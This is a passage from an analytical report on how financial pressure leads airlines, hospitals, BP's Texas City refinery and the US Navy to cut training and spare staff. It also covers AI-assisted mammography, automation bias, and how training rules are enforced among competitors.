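Rose estimated *b*₁ at −0.969. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, would therefore have about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the early-1980s rate, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% fewer accidents to 1% more.

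When Rose compared each airline with its own average over the period, the relationship between profits and accidents became stronger and more precise. Lasting differences in management quality, which could make some airlines both more profitable and safer, therefore can't easily explain it.

The effect seems to come mainly from the smaller airlines in the sample. For them, the same rise in margin went with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. The accident data were too limited to establish that the groups differed. The contrast was sharper for incidents, which are hazardous events that don't cause serious harm. From 1981 to 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but with more at large ones. However, airlines report their own incidents, and a careful airline may report more.

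Several earlier studies that Rose cites found little correlation between airlines' finances and their accident rates. She attributed this to the studies' small samples. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An airline's chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% by which it missed or exceeded its profit goal. This may be because managers are most tempted to trim safety spending when a small saving would be enough to meet a target. If so, an airline in deep financial trouble may be less of a worry than one just short of its goal.

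In 2026, EASA published a study of how working conditions and employment affect aviation safety. Staff at airlines with different business models perceived their working conditions differently, but the airlines did not necessarily differ in their number of safety events. The study drew on academic research, safety reports, information from airlines and surveys of workers, according to *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues as key aviation safety concerns* (2026) from ETF, the European transport workers' union federation. EASA acknowledged that it lacked much of the data it needed to connect working conditions with safety.

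A study that finds no relationship is only weak evidence that cuts are harmless, because accidents are rare. Rose's 30 years of data included about 980 accidents, most of them not fatal. A simple comparison of two equally large groups of airlines would need around 3,000 accidents in each group to reliably detect a 7% difference. Flying has since become much safer, so a study of recent years would include even fewer accidents.

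None of these studies measured training. An airline short of money might also postpone maintenance, keep older aircraft or hire less experienced staff, and the accident figures can't separate the effects of these choices from those of cutting pilot training. Rose suggested that the largest airlines may show no effect because the FAA watches them more closely, leaving smaller ones more freedom to cut. She thought the agency could use this pattern to decide where to send its inspectors.

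## How hospitals have cut training and spare staff

The accident studies could not separate airlines' training cuts from their other savings. Training cuts are easier to examine in England's National Health Service (NHS), because ministers have published the yearly size of one of its training funds.

### England's fund for continuing training

Until 2023, a public body called Health Education England gave hospitals and other NHS employers money to develop their existing staff. Some of it paid for courses that nurses took after qualifying. *Nurses* (Hammond, 2019), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, put the fund at £205.0 million in 2015–16, £104.3 million in 2016–17 and £83.5 million in each of the following two years. That is a fall of 59% in two years, so the widely reported figure of about 60% is right.

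Nursing in Practice's *CPD funding cut across England, finds Council of Deans* reported that regional bodies planned to cut funding for this training by 13% to 45% in 2016–17, except in Wessex, which planned no cut. The north-east faced the largest cut.

Health Education England cut roughly £100 million from its continuing professional development (CPD) budget in the first year and spent it on nursing degrees, which Hammond said produced about 3,000 extra nurses. The body's chair called this "a trade-off", according to HSJ's *CPD budget cuts were ‘trade-off’ for more nurses*. The loss to qualified nurses was harder to see than the gain in student numbers, because nobody was counting the courses that qualified nurses didn't take.

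The published figures don't show how much less training nurses received, because the fund also covered other professions and employers spent their own money too. Some hospitals may have made up part of the loss, but Hammond said nobody collected central figures on employers' spending. Health Education England's strategy director made a similar objection in HuffPost's *Nurses And Midwives Facing 'Deep Cuts' To Funding For Training And Education*, saying that continuing training was mainly the employer's responsibility and that his organisation had never had a specific budget for it.

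The fund also paid for courses in subjects such as prescribing and dementia care, which mostly add new skills. The cut is therefore good evidence that training budgets are easy to take money from, but it reveals little about whether staff are keeping the skills they need to take over from automation.

### What the government restored

Quince (2023), in *NHS*, told Parliament that in September 2019 the government announced £210 million to give every NHS nurse, midwife and allied health professional (such as a physiotherapist) £1,000 for training over three years. That would cover 210,000 people, but the NHS in England employed more than 280,000 nurses alone. The government could therefore keep its promise only if it added money later or many staff left their share unspent.

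According to Smyth's *Midwives and Nurses* (2024), the health department's contribution to the training ended in March 2023. NHS England, which runs the service and had absorbed Health Education England, agreed to keep supporting the training. Its 2024–25 funding guide, *Section 1*, still listed a workforce development stream for existing staff.

By July 2026, NHS training budgets were inconsistent and dedicated funding was lacking, according to *Trained for Tomorrow*, the report of an inquiry into NHS education (Tuckett-Jones, 2026). Some staff told the inquiry that they used their own time for training they needed to remain clinically safe. This shifts the burden of training from employer to worker, as also happens with self-employed pilots, although the inquiry did not count how many staff were affected.

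From January 2026 the government also withdrew apprenticeship levy funding from most master's-level apprenticeships, which hospitals had used to train experienced staff for advanced roles. NHS Employers' *NHS England confirms mitigation funding for Level 7 apprenticeships* (2025) reported that five health professions would keep their funding until 2029. The government has capped that funding at £8.4 million a year for new apprentices, according to Smyth's *NHS* (2026).

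### Nobody to cover the shift

Covering for a nurse who is away on a course often costs more than the course fee. The £1,000 budget came to £333 a year over three years. At an assumed £25 an hour for a replacement nurse, covering one 12-hour shift would take £300 of that and leave £33 for the course.

Many NHS employers lack the resources to create training posts for advanced practice or to pay someone to do the trainee's normal work, according to the government's *NHS Pay Review Body written evidence 2026 to 2027*. The document also reports that employers in prosthetics and orthotics, a small profession that fits artificial limbs and braces, took on apprentices while NHS England offered training grants. The next year there were no grants and no apprentices started, because services this small have no slack and depended on the modest subsidy to train anyone.

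Scotland addressed the problem in its 2023–24 pay deal, which obliged NHS health boards to give staff protected learning time. In England, Tuckett-Jones notes, no employer framework makes cover for staff on training a minimum requirement. An English hospital can therefore cut this cover to save money without breaking any rule.

Planning guidance for 2025–26 told English hospitals to cut spending on agency workers by 30% and on "bank" staff, who take extra shifts at their own hospital, by 10%. Replacing expensive agency workers with permanent staff may be sensible, but employers told NHS Employers that strict controls on filling vacancies were making it hard to keep services safe. These staffing cuts probably make it harder to release people for training, but neither the guidance nor the employers' comments measure that.

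People who teach nurses have lost jobs too. Through freedom of information requests, the Royal College of Nursing found 103 redundancies and severances in English universities' nursing departments in 2024–25, up from eight in 2020–21. Those cuts mainly threaten the supply of new nurses. US hospitals mostly pay for continuing training out of their own budgets, so cuts to it seldom appear in public accounts.

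### Working on paper

Hospital staff in every specialty need to be able to care for patients when the computers are down, but many have never had to learn how. In 2008 only about 9% of US hospitals had at least a basic electronic record system, and by 2015 about 84% did. A nurse who qualified after that may never have worked a shift with paper charts.

On 8 May 2024, Ascension, a US chain of about 140 hospitals, detected a ransomware attack. Its staff lost access to electronic records, some phones, and the systems they used to order tests and drugs. Some hospitals diverted ambulances to other hospitals. Ascension finished restoring access to the records on 14 June, more than five weeks later.

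Doctors and nurses had to write orders and notes by hand and carry them between departments. They also lost the software that checks a scanned barcode to confirm that a nurse has the right drug for the patient. In June 2024, more than a dozen clinicians told KFF Health News and Michigan Public that this had led to medication errors and lost or delayed test results. A nurse in Wichita, Kansas, said he nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing. Interviews like these can show which safeguards were lost, but not how much more often errors happened than usual.

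Ascension had said the day after the attack that its care teams were trained for this kind of disruption. That may have been true of a short disruption. Federal guidance from 2016 recommends keeping enough paper forms on a ward for at least eight hours, while the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, advised them in 2023 to plan for four weeks or longer without critical technology. A nurse who can manage on paper until the end of a shift may not have practised finding a week-old test result in a pile of folders.

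Even the plans for short outages often fail. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 safety reports from US hospitals that mentioned an outage. In 46% of them, the hospital had no procedure for working without the system, or staff had not followed the one it had.

Outages appear to kill some patients. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay compared US hospitals hit by ransomware with hospitals that weren't. Among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. They estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients. The estimate doesn't show how many of those patients would have lived if staff had been better at working on paper, and how many would have needed a working scanner or laboratory.

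In some outages, the disruption clearly comes more from lost capacity than from staff being out of practice. In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, the company that runs blood testing for several large London hospitals. Staff delivered printed results by hand, but more practice with paper would not have replaced the laboratory's lost capacity. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures, and King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood result had contributed to a patient's death. A hospital's ability to work without its automated systems depends on spare equipment and stocks as well as on people.

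### Is an outage drill worth the money?

The cyberattack on Synnovis cost it an estimated £32.7 million. Ascension reported a net loss of $1.1 billion for the year to June 2024 and said the attack on its own systems had interrupted a financial recovery, though not all of that loss came from the attack. The cost is easier to isolate at a single hospital, the University of Vermont Medical Center, where an attack in 2020 cost more than $50 million, mostly in lost revenue.

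Drills are far cheaper. If a hospital's 2,000 clinical staff each spend two hours a year practising with paper records, at an assumed $60 an hour, the cost is $240,000. Medicare requires hospitals to hold two emergency exercises a year, but a hospital can use them to rehearse a flood or a mass shooting instead of a computer outage. Federal guidance recommends an unannounced computer-outage drill every year, but hospitals don't have to hold one.

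The financial case for the drill is weaker than these totals suggest. Suppose a $50 million outage hits a given hospital once in 50 years, for an average cost of $1 million a year. The drill pays for itself only if it prevents about a quarter of that loss. It probably can't, because most of the loss comes from cancelled operations and bills the hospital can't send, and better paper charting by nurses doesn't fix either. The drill mainly prevents harm to patients, and the hospital bears only part of the cost of that harm. A finance director could reasonably conclude that backup servers are the better buy, which would leave patients with staff who had never practised for an outage.

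### The second reader in breast screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). This is expensive and radiologists are scarce, so screening is an obvious use for AI. Researchers properly tested the saving before most programmes adopted it.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for the riskier images the software also marked suspicious areas.

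Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) added interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed in the two years after a clear result. The screening had missed many of these cancers.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
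| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and the screening found 29% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, matters too. It was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but it doesn't establish an improvement.

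This is strong evidence that a screening programme can drop most of the second readings while the AI works. An earlier trial in Stockholm, ScreenTrustCAD, supports the same conclusion. Two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists.

The trials did not measure how well the radiologists read without AI afterwards. The contested Polish colonoscopy study compared unaided detection before and after doctors began using AI, but breast screening has no equivalent study. The closest evidence is about reliance on AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly and inexperienced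 ones 80%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 46% and 20%. The radiologists may have been able to read those images correctly alone, but readers who defer to wrong suggestions are a poor check on the AI.

The saving also reduces how many readers a programme can keep. British screening radiologists must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Under double reading, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year has 200,000 readings to share out, enough for 40 readers to meet the minimum. At the MASAI rate it has about 115,000, enough for 23. If the AI then became unavailable for a long period, those 23 would each have to do about 8,700 readings a year to restore double reading. If readings with AI count towards the 5,000, a radiologist can also meet the minimum without ever reading a mammogram unaided.

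This may not matter much if the software fails outright, because screening can usually wait a few days or weeks for a repair. That makes it close to Bainbridge's case of a process that is cheap to stop. The more serious risk is an AI that keeps running but gets worse, perhaps after a hospital buys new X-ray machines, because nobody would know to stop using it. To find out whether readers could catch that, Britain could use PERFORMS, a test on mammograms with known answers that its screening radiologists already take regularly. Giving them the test without AI before and after a programme adopts it would supply the missing data cheaply.

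### Hospital finances and patient harm

Breast screening programmes can cut the number of human readings because automation replaces them, but a hospital short of money may cut staff with nothing to take over their work. Several studies have examined the effect of such cuts on patients.

*Hospital Finances and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Encinosa and Bernard, 2005) used records of major surgery in Florida from 1996 to 2000 to follow each hospital over time, much as Rose did with airlines. When a hospital's profit margin fell, its patients became significantly more likely to suffer a safety problem, such as a complication that good care usually prevents. The study doesn't show what the hospitals had cut. Margins could also have fallen because of another problem that harmed patients directly, such as losing good managers.

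Private equity firms buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within a few years. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 US hospitals before and after such a takeover with 259 similar hospitals that had none, using data on about 4.8 million Medicare hospital stays from 2009 to 2019. Infections, falls and other harms that patients acquired in hospital rose by 25% relative to the comparison hospitals, or about 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals placed fewer lines.

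The takeovers don't seem to make every kind of care worse. Deaths in hospital fell slightly afterward, perhaps because the hospitals were treating younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, though the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. Another study of Medicare patients, by Cerullo and colleagues (2022), found that deaths among heart attack patients fell at hospitals that private equity firms had bought.

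*Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan et al., 2025) found that the number of full-time staff at acquired hospitals fell by about 12% relative to comparison hospitals. Spending on salaries fell by 18% in emergency departments and 16% in intensive care. Deaths in the emergency department rose by 7 per 10,000 visits, or about 13%. The timing makes staff cuts a plausible cause, but the new owners also made other changes and had not chosen the hospitals at random.

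All of this evidence is about staffing. A hospital with 12% fewer people can spare fewer of them for training and for outages. But none of the takeover studies recorded how much training the remaining staff received, so they can't show whether the hospitals cut courses or simulator sessions.

Aiken and colleagues (2014) looked separately at the number of nurses and their education, using deaths after common operations among 422,730 patients at 300 hospitals in nine European countries. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of dying within 30 days, and each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of nurses with a bachelor's degree was associated with 7% lower odds. The study compared hospitals at one point in time, so the lower odds may reflect other ways in which hospitals with better-educated nurses are better. Nurses also complete their degrees before they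 start work, so the study doesn't show what happens to patients when a hospital stops paying to keep its nurses' skills up.

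## Training cuts at refineries, in the US Navy and among employers at large

Accident investigators may obtain an employer's training budget and then work out what the people on shift didn't know, so they can sometimes show what hospital statistics can't. One of the fullest such investigations was at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion.

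### The cuts at Texas City

BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco at the end of 1998. The next year, BP's chief executive set a target of cutting each business unit's cash costs by at least 25% by 2001. One refinery's leader thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final investigation report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Texas City reduced its fixed costs by 23% within a year. Its written strategy was to cut costs faster than other refiners.

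In 1994 Amoco had already compared staffing at Texas City and an Indiana refinery with that of competitors, using an industry index. Matching the average of the leanest quarter of refineries would have meant 18% fewer staff and saved $22 million to $33 million. Matching the leanest of all would have meant 31% fewer staff and saved $42 million to $61 million. Crews would then have been large enough for normal running, with nobody spare for absences or emergency shutdowns.

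Training was an early target. In 1999 the refinery's managers agreed to drop all training that federal safety rules didn't require, for the "short term". They also agreed to close the central training organisation and give control-room operators less training. Between 1998 and 2004, the training budget for BP's sites in the area fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and the training staff from 28 to eight. About 60% of both served Texas City. (An earlier statement, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues* (2006), put the staff at 30 in 1997.)

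The short-term cuts lasted at least five years. In 2003 and 2004 the budget still covered only initial training and the refresher courses the law required, so experienced operators could expect only those refreshers. The training coordinator for the unit that later exploded spent about 5% of his time training people and much of the rest filling in for absent managers and working on other projects.

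BP moved much of its teaching from classrooms to computers, which its head of training called "a business decision to minimize costs". The computer courses taught facts, such as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment. Operators learned most of the rest on the job, so a trainee saw the unit start up only if a startup occurred during his training.

The training department began asking for simulators in 2000. An internal review in 2001 called for either a simulator or regular drills in which a crew talks through an emergency. In 2003, after an incident elsewhere in the refinery, investigators recommended that managers consider simulator training for all control-room operators. BP's chemical plant next door had simulators, but the operators of this unit never got one, mainly because of the cost of buying and updating it. The records of the operator on duty during the explosion list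 a single drill.

BP cut the control room's staff as well. In 1999 it gave one operator the work of two, and in 2001 it added a third processing unit to the job. BP estimated that running all three units in steady conditions took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. Reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second operator for start-ups, when the work is much heavier, but on the day of the explosion there was only one.

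### What better training could have changed

That morning, the crew was restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. For more than three hours, liquid flowed into a tower while the valve that should have let it out stayed closed. The level gauge showed 7.9 feet and falling when the liquid was actually 158 feet deep. A backup alarm failed, and the window for checking the level by eye was too dirty to see through. Liquid spilled over into a vent stack and burst out of the top, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour.

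Even without a working gauge, the operator could have found the problem by comparing how much liquid had gone into the tower with how much had come out. The control system displayed the two flows on separate screens and didn't calculate the difference. BP hadn't taught its operators to calculate it, or explained what could happen if a tower overfilled. The danger was well known in the industry. Before a 1994 explosion at a Texaco refinery in Wales, operators had overfilled a tower in much the same way, and they hadn't known how to do the calculation either. Most of the airline pilots in Casner's study trusted false readings, as the BP operator had.

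The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that inadequate training contributed to the accident but could not show that a better-trained operator would have prevented it. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. Investigators thought fatigue had probably made him and his colleagues focus on spikes in pressure without asking what was causing them. After a rushed conversation by phone and radio, he also believed that a colleague had told him not to send the liquid to storage.

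Other measures would have protected people however well the operator was trained. An automatic shutdown could have stopped the flow into the tower. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, as stopping the flow into a tower usually is. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe. All 15 people who died were in or near work trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the vent stack. These measures would have been better protection against this accident than training, but BP had cut training without putting them in place.

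BP disputed the Board's account of its spending. A spokesman told reporters that capital and operating spending at the refinery had risen steadily, particularly from 2001 to 2004 (CBS News, *Report Chides BP Over Fatal Fire*, 2006). He also said that BP's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as root causes (EHS Today, *CSB*, 2007). When the final report came out, BP expressed "strong disagreement" with many of its findings (Dittrick, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, 2007).

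The Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, agreed that spending had risen after 2000, but she told Congress that most of the increase went to environmental projects and emergency needs (Merritt, 2007, *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*). Total spending can rise even when the training budget is halved, and much of the evidence for the training cuts comes from BP's own audits, emails and managers. BP's objection is stronger against the claim that the cuts caused the explosion.

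### Why managers accepted the risk

The training cut saved Texas City about $840,000 a year by 2004, if the refinery's share of the budget stayed at 60%. The lost training would have been worth that much to BP if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1.5 billion accident by one in 1,800. The refinery's managers knew the danger was much greater than that. Eight days before the explosion, they presented a plan that listed as a key risk that someone would be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. So the cut may well have been a bad decision for BP's shareholders, even without counting the harm to anyone else.

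The way BP judged its managers explains more. According to Merritt, safety counted for only 10% in their pay plans, and BP measured it only by the rate of recordable injuries, most of which come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. In 2004 Texas City's rate was the lowest in its history and about a third of the industry average, although three workers died there that year. Nine managers had also run the refinery since 1997. A manager could earn a bonus for meeting a cost target and leave before the consequences appeared, much like the manager with a three-year horizon in Caosun and Aral's model.

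### The Navy's box of discs

BP was trying to cut costs faster than its competitors. The US Navy has no commercial rivals, but it made a similar cut in 2003.

The Navy's surface warfare officers run its ships, and the junior ones take turns directing the ship's steering. Before 2003, new officers took a 16-week classroom course, according to an interview with a Navy captain published by Defense Media Network. The Navy then closed the course and sent new officers straight to their ships with a packet of computer discs. It expected to save more than $15 million a year, according to Wills's *Circles in Surface Warfare Training*.

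Besides saving money, the Navy hoped that having new officers learn at sea would solve several problems. In a 2001 survey, only a third of junior officers planned to stay beyond their first commitment. New officers were taking an average of 17 months on board to qualify, which left their captains only a few months with a qualified officer before the next posting. Some graduates thought the course was poor, and said that instructors rushed through hour-long lessons in 20 minutes. Wills found that the Navy had no studies showing how learning at sea would improve retention.

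Some of the work of training moved from the school to the ships. Captains and their officers had to teach, and the trainees had to study while leading a division of sailors. In 2009, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School reported on 733 officers who had learned this way and then attended a three-week course ashore. Their scores in a test on arrival varied with the type of ship they had served on, where it was based and what they had studied at university. Nearly all of these gaps disappeared after classroom teaching. In 2010 the admiral responsible for preparing the fleet told Congress that the disc programme was a "flat-out failure".

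A wider plan to move Navy training out of the classroom failed in a similar way. Like BP, the Navy made the savings before it had a working substitute. According to Navy Times' *Navy's massive training overhaul faces long-term threat* (2018), an official review found that the Navy had not paid enough of the upfront costs and had redirected money for improvements to other programmes. Funding for classroom instructors fell by 21%, but the computer-based training meant to replace them was never complete.

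The Navy had reversed most of the cut by 2017, when 17 sailors died in two collisions that people often connect with the discs. It added a four-week introductory course and then, in October 2012, opened a new basic course. By 2017, officers received nine weeks of teaching before joining a ship and five weeks after their first assignment at sea, only two weeks less in total than before 2003. Most of the junior officers on duty in 2017 had probably never trained from discs. Officers who had trained from them would have been in the Navy for about five to 14 years, so some were probably supervising the juniors, but this connects the discs only weakly to the collisions.

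The restored training still had gaps. *Navy* (2017), a news report on the Navy's review, says the basic course covered only about half the fundamentals officers needed. The review found shortcomings in the training, experience or proficiency of the people on watch in all four of that year's serious accidents. When the Navy checked officers' ship-driving skills in early 2018, inspectors had concerns about more than 80% of the officers, according to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019).

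The Navy then planned to triple the hours of initial ship-driving training by 2021. Stars and Stripes' *Navy lacks means to evaluate success of revamped ship-driving training* put the planned investment at more than $467 million up to the 2025 fiscal year. Nine years without the old course would have saved about $135 million at the rate the Navy expected. The larger sum also pays for two new simulator centres and far more practice than officers had in 2003, so it is more than the price of undoing the cut. Two years after the collisions, GAO found that officers' skills had not improved, Navy Times reported. Senior officials told GAO that it could take 16 years or more to know whether the new training had produced captains who were better at driving ships.

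The Navy case shows that an organisation under budget pressure can cut training without a competitor forcing it to. But it concerns people learning a job for the first time, so it is weaker evidence about keeping up skills that a machine normally makes unnecessary.

### Injuries at firms under financial pressure

Two famous accidents can't show how common such cuts are. Larger studies have used workplace injuries, which employers have to record. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw found that injury rates at US firms rose with debt and after a loss of cash flow, and fell when firms received extra cash. They also found that firms with more injuries lost substantial market value, so shareholders may have lost more than the firms saved.

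*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared US firms that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were about 5% to 15% higher in the first group. Those firms also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, which managers can cut quickly. This fits Madsen's finding that airlines were least safe when their profits were close to their goal.

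The link was stronger where a firm's workers' compensation premiums depended less on its claims, and where unions were weaker. Managers seem to have taken more risks with safety when the firm paid less of the cost of injuries and when workers had less power to object.

Neither study isolates the effect of training, and injuries also rise when workers are tired or hurried or their machines are badly maintained. Injury rates are also an unreliable measure of workers' ability to take over from automation, since the rate at Texas City was at a record low when its operators were unprepared for a faulty gauge. The studies are good evidence that firms under financial pressure economise on safety, but only indirect evidence that they let this ability decline.

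### Training in recessions

If employers cut training when they are short of money, training should fall in recessions. But a recession also makes training cheaper, because part of the cost of a course is the work employees would otherwise have done, and that work is worth less when orders are down.

In *The Cyclicality of Skill Acquisition* (2012), Méndez and Sepúlveda followed a sample of Americans over 19 years and found that total training didn't rise or fall with the economy. Employer-paid training fell in downturns, while training paid for in other ways rose. This resembles the shift in costs from airlines and hospitals to their staff, although people who pay for their own courses in a recession may be preparing for a different job.

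British employers mostly kept training through the recession of 2008–09, according to Felstead, Green and Jewson (2012) in *An analysis of the impact of the 2008–9 recession on the provision of training in the UK*. Many said they couldn't cut training below a certain level because of legal requirements, business needs or customer demands. Some found cheaper ways to train the same number of people, such as using their own staff as teachers.

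Surveys that count how many people receive training can miss that kind of saving. Green, Felstead and colleagues (2016), in *The Declining Volume of Workers' Training in Britain*, estimated that the amount of training per worker fell by about half between 1997 and 2012. The share of workers who received any training changed much less, so the decline came mainly from shorter training. Training at Texas City would also have looked stable in a survey that asked only whether operators had received any, since BP kept the required courses and put much of the rest on computers.

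During recessions, employers therefore seem to keep the training that a regulator or customer will check, and to save money by shortening the rest or lowering its quality, rather than abandon training altogether. The training they cut back probably includes practice for rare failures.

### Fewer junior jobs

AI may also reduce training by removing the jobs in which people learn. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work at the same firms. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the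 work themselves.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used data on about 285,000 US employers to compare firms that adopted AI with those that did not. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build AI into its operations. Junior employment fell at adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The decline came mostly from adopters hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing more of them.

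Firms that advertise such jobs differ from other firms, and US technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Markets*, found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Their data run only to 2024, when AI systems could do much less, and an average for a whole occupation can hide a fall among beginners. The American evidence justifies taking the decline in junior hiring seriously, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline AI caused.

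Becker's equation suggests why AI could have this effect. The trainee in the earlier example earned $40,000 during her training year, the $60,000 her work could have been worth minus the $20,000 cost of training her. If AI did the routine part of her job so cheaply that her work was worth only $30,000, her wage would fall to $10,000. Few people could live on that, and it would be below the legal minimum for a full-time job in most rich countries. The employer would have to bear some of the training cost or not hire her. None of these three studies measured how much training the remaining juniors received.

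### Work reserved for people without AI

Some employers deliberately keep part of the work away from AI. Singh and colleagues mention that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI on it. They also list several other methods: settings where nobody uses AI, a minimum number of cases that workers must handle alone before getting access, access in stages, and a rule that people commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

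These methods differ in cost and in which skills they protect. Requiring a minimum number of cases slows a new worker down for a limited time, so it costs about as much as ordinary training. It helps people acquire a skill but doesn't maintain it once they have access. Committing to a judgment first adds time to every case, but it gives experienced staff regular practice and might make radiologists less likely to defer to a wrong suggestion. Shell's rule probably costs little, since framing a problem is often a small part of solving it, but an employee can follow the rule for years without practising the rest of the task.

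In a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders said they already saw people losing skills, and more than 60% expected this to become a real threat within three to five years. The survey doesn't show how many of them were paying to prevent it. BP's managers had also been told for years that their operators needed more training, and an outside audit in 2003 reached the same conclusion.

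## How training rules have been enforced among competitors

The outside auditors told BP that its operators needed more training, but they had no power to make the company provide it. Even a regulator with that power can fail if firms that follow its rule lose business to firms that don't. Enforcement among competitors means inspecting all of them and penalizing any that drop a shared requirement, so that none gains by doing so. Aviation, shipping and nuclear power have each set up some version of this system, and insurers could in principle provide another.

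### When it pays to comply

A firm that cares only about profit will follow a training rule if

*b* + *pF* ≥ *c* + *m*

where *c* is the yearly cost of the training, *m* is the profit the firm loses to rivals that cut theirs, *b* is what it saves by having fewer accidents, *p* is the chance that inspectors catch it if it cuts, and *F* is the penalty.

An airline's extra simulator session costs $18 million a year. If the practice saves it $5 million a year in accident costs, and rivals that skip the practice take $4 million a year of its profit (*m*), the airline gains $17 million a year by cutting the session. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the penalty has to reach $170 million to remove that gain. If every rival complies, *m* is zero and a $130 million penalty is enough.

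| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if rivals cut | Penalty needed if rivals comply |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $17 million | $13 million |
| 50% | $34 million | $26 million |
| 10% | $170 million | $130 million |
| 1% | $1.7 billion | $1.3 billion |

On paper, regulators can impose a penalty of this size by grounding the airline. If its 100 million passengers a year pay an assumed $150 each, it takes in about $41 million a day, so a four-day grounding would cost it about $164 million in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, because parked aircraft burn no fuel. But the grounding would strand more than a million passengers, and an airline might reasonably bet that no regulator would do that over missed simulator sessions. A higher chance of detection is usually a more believable threat than a higher penalty.

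When a penalty falls between the two columns, whether the airline complies depends on what its rivals do. With 10% detection and a penalty of $150 million, the expected penalty is $15 million, which is enough to make the airline comply if all its rivals comply, but too little if they all cut. If *m* rises in proportion to the share of rivals that cut, the airline complies as long as no more than half of them do. An industry could therefore follow a rule for years even though enforcement was too weak to restore compliance once most firms had stopped. Competitors that inspectors can't reach, such as foreign airlines on the same routes, keep *m* above zero for everyone else.

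The relevant *b* is the saving managers expect, which can be far from the actual saving. Texas City's managers cut training that was probably worth more to BP's shareholders than it cost. A penalty within a year may influence such managers more than a larger loss that comes only if there is an accident.

The five arrangements below differ mainly in who inspects and what the inspectors can take away.

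| Arrangement | Who inspects | What a failing firm can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Practice floors | The national regulator | The use of workers who are out of practice |
| Ratings of foreign regulators | The FAA | New routes to the United States |
| Port inspection | Officials of the country the ship visits | The ship's freedom to sail |
| Nuclear peer inspection | An institute funded by the plants' owners | Cheaper insurance and the respect of other executives |
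| Liability insurance | The insurer, if it chooses to | Cheaper cover |

### Minimum practice for pilots and reactor operators

A practice floor is a competence mandate that sets a minimum amount of recent practice. US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan describe a stricter floor for licensed operators of US nuclear reactors, who must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter, which is 11% or 12% of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

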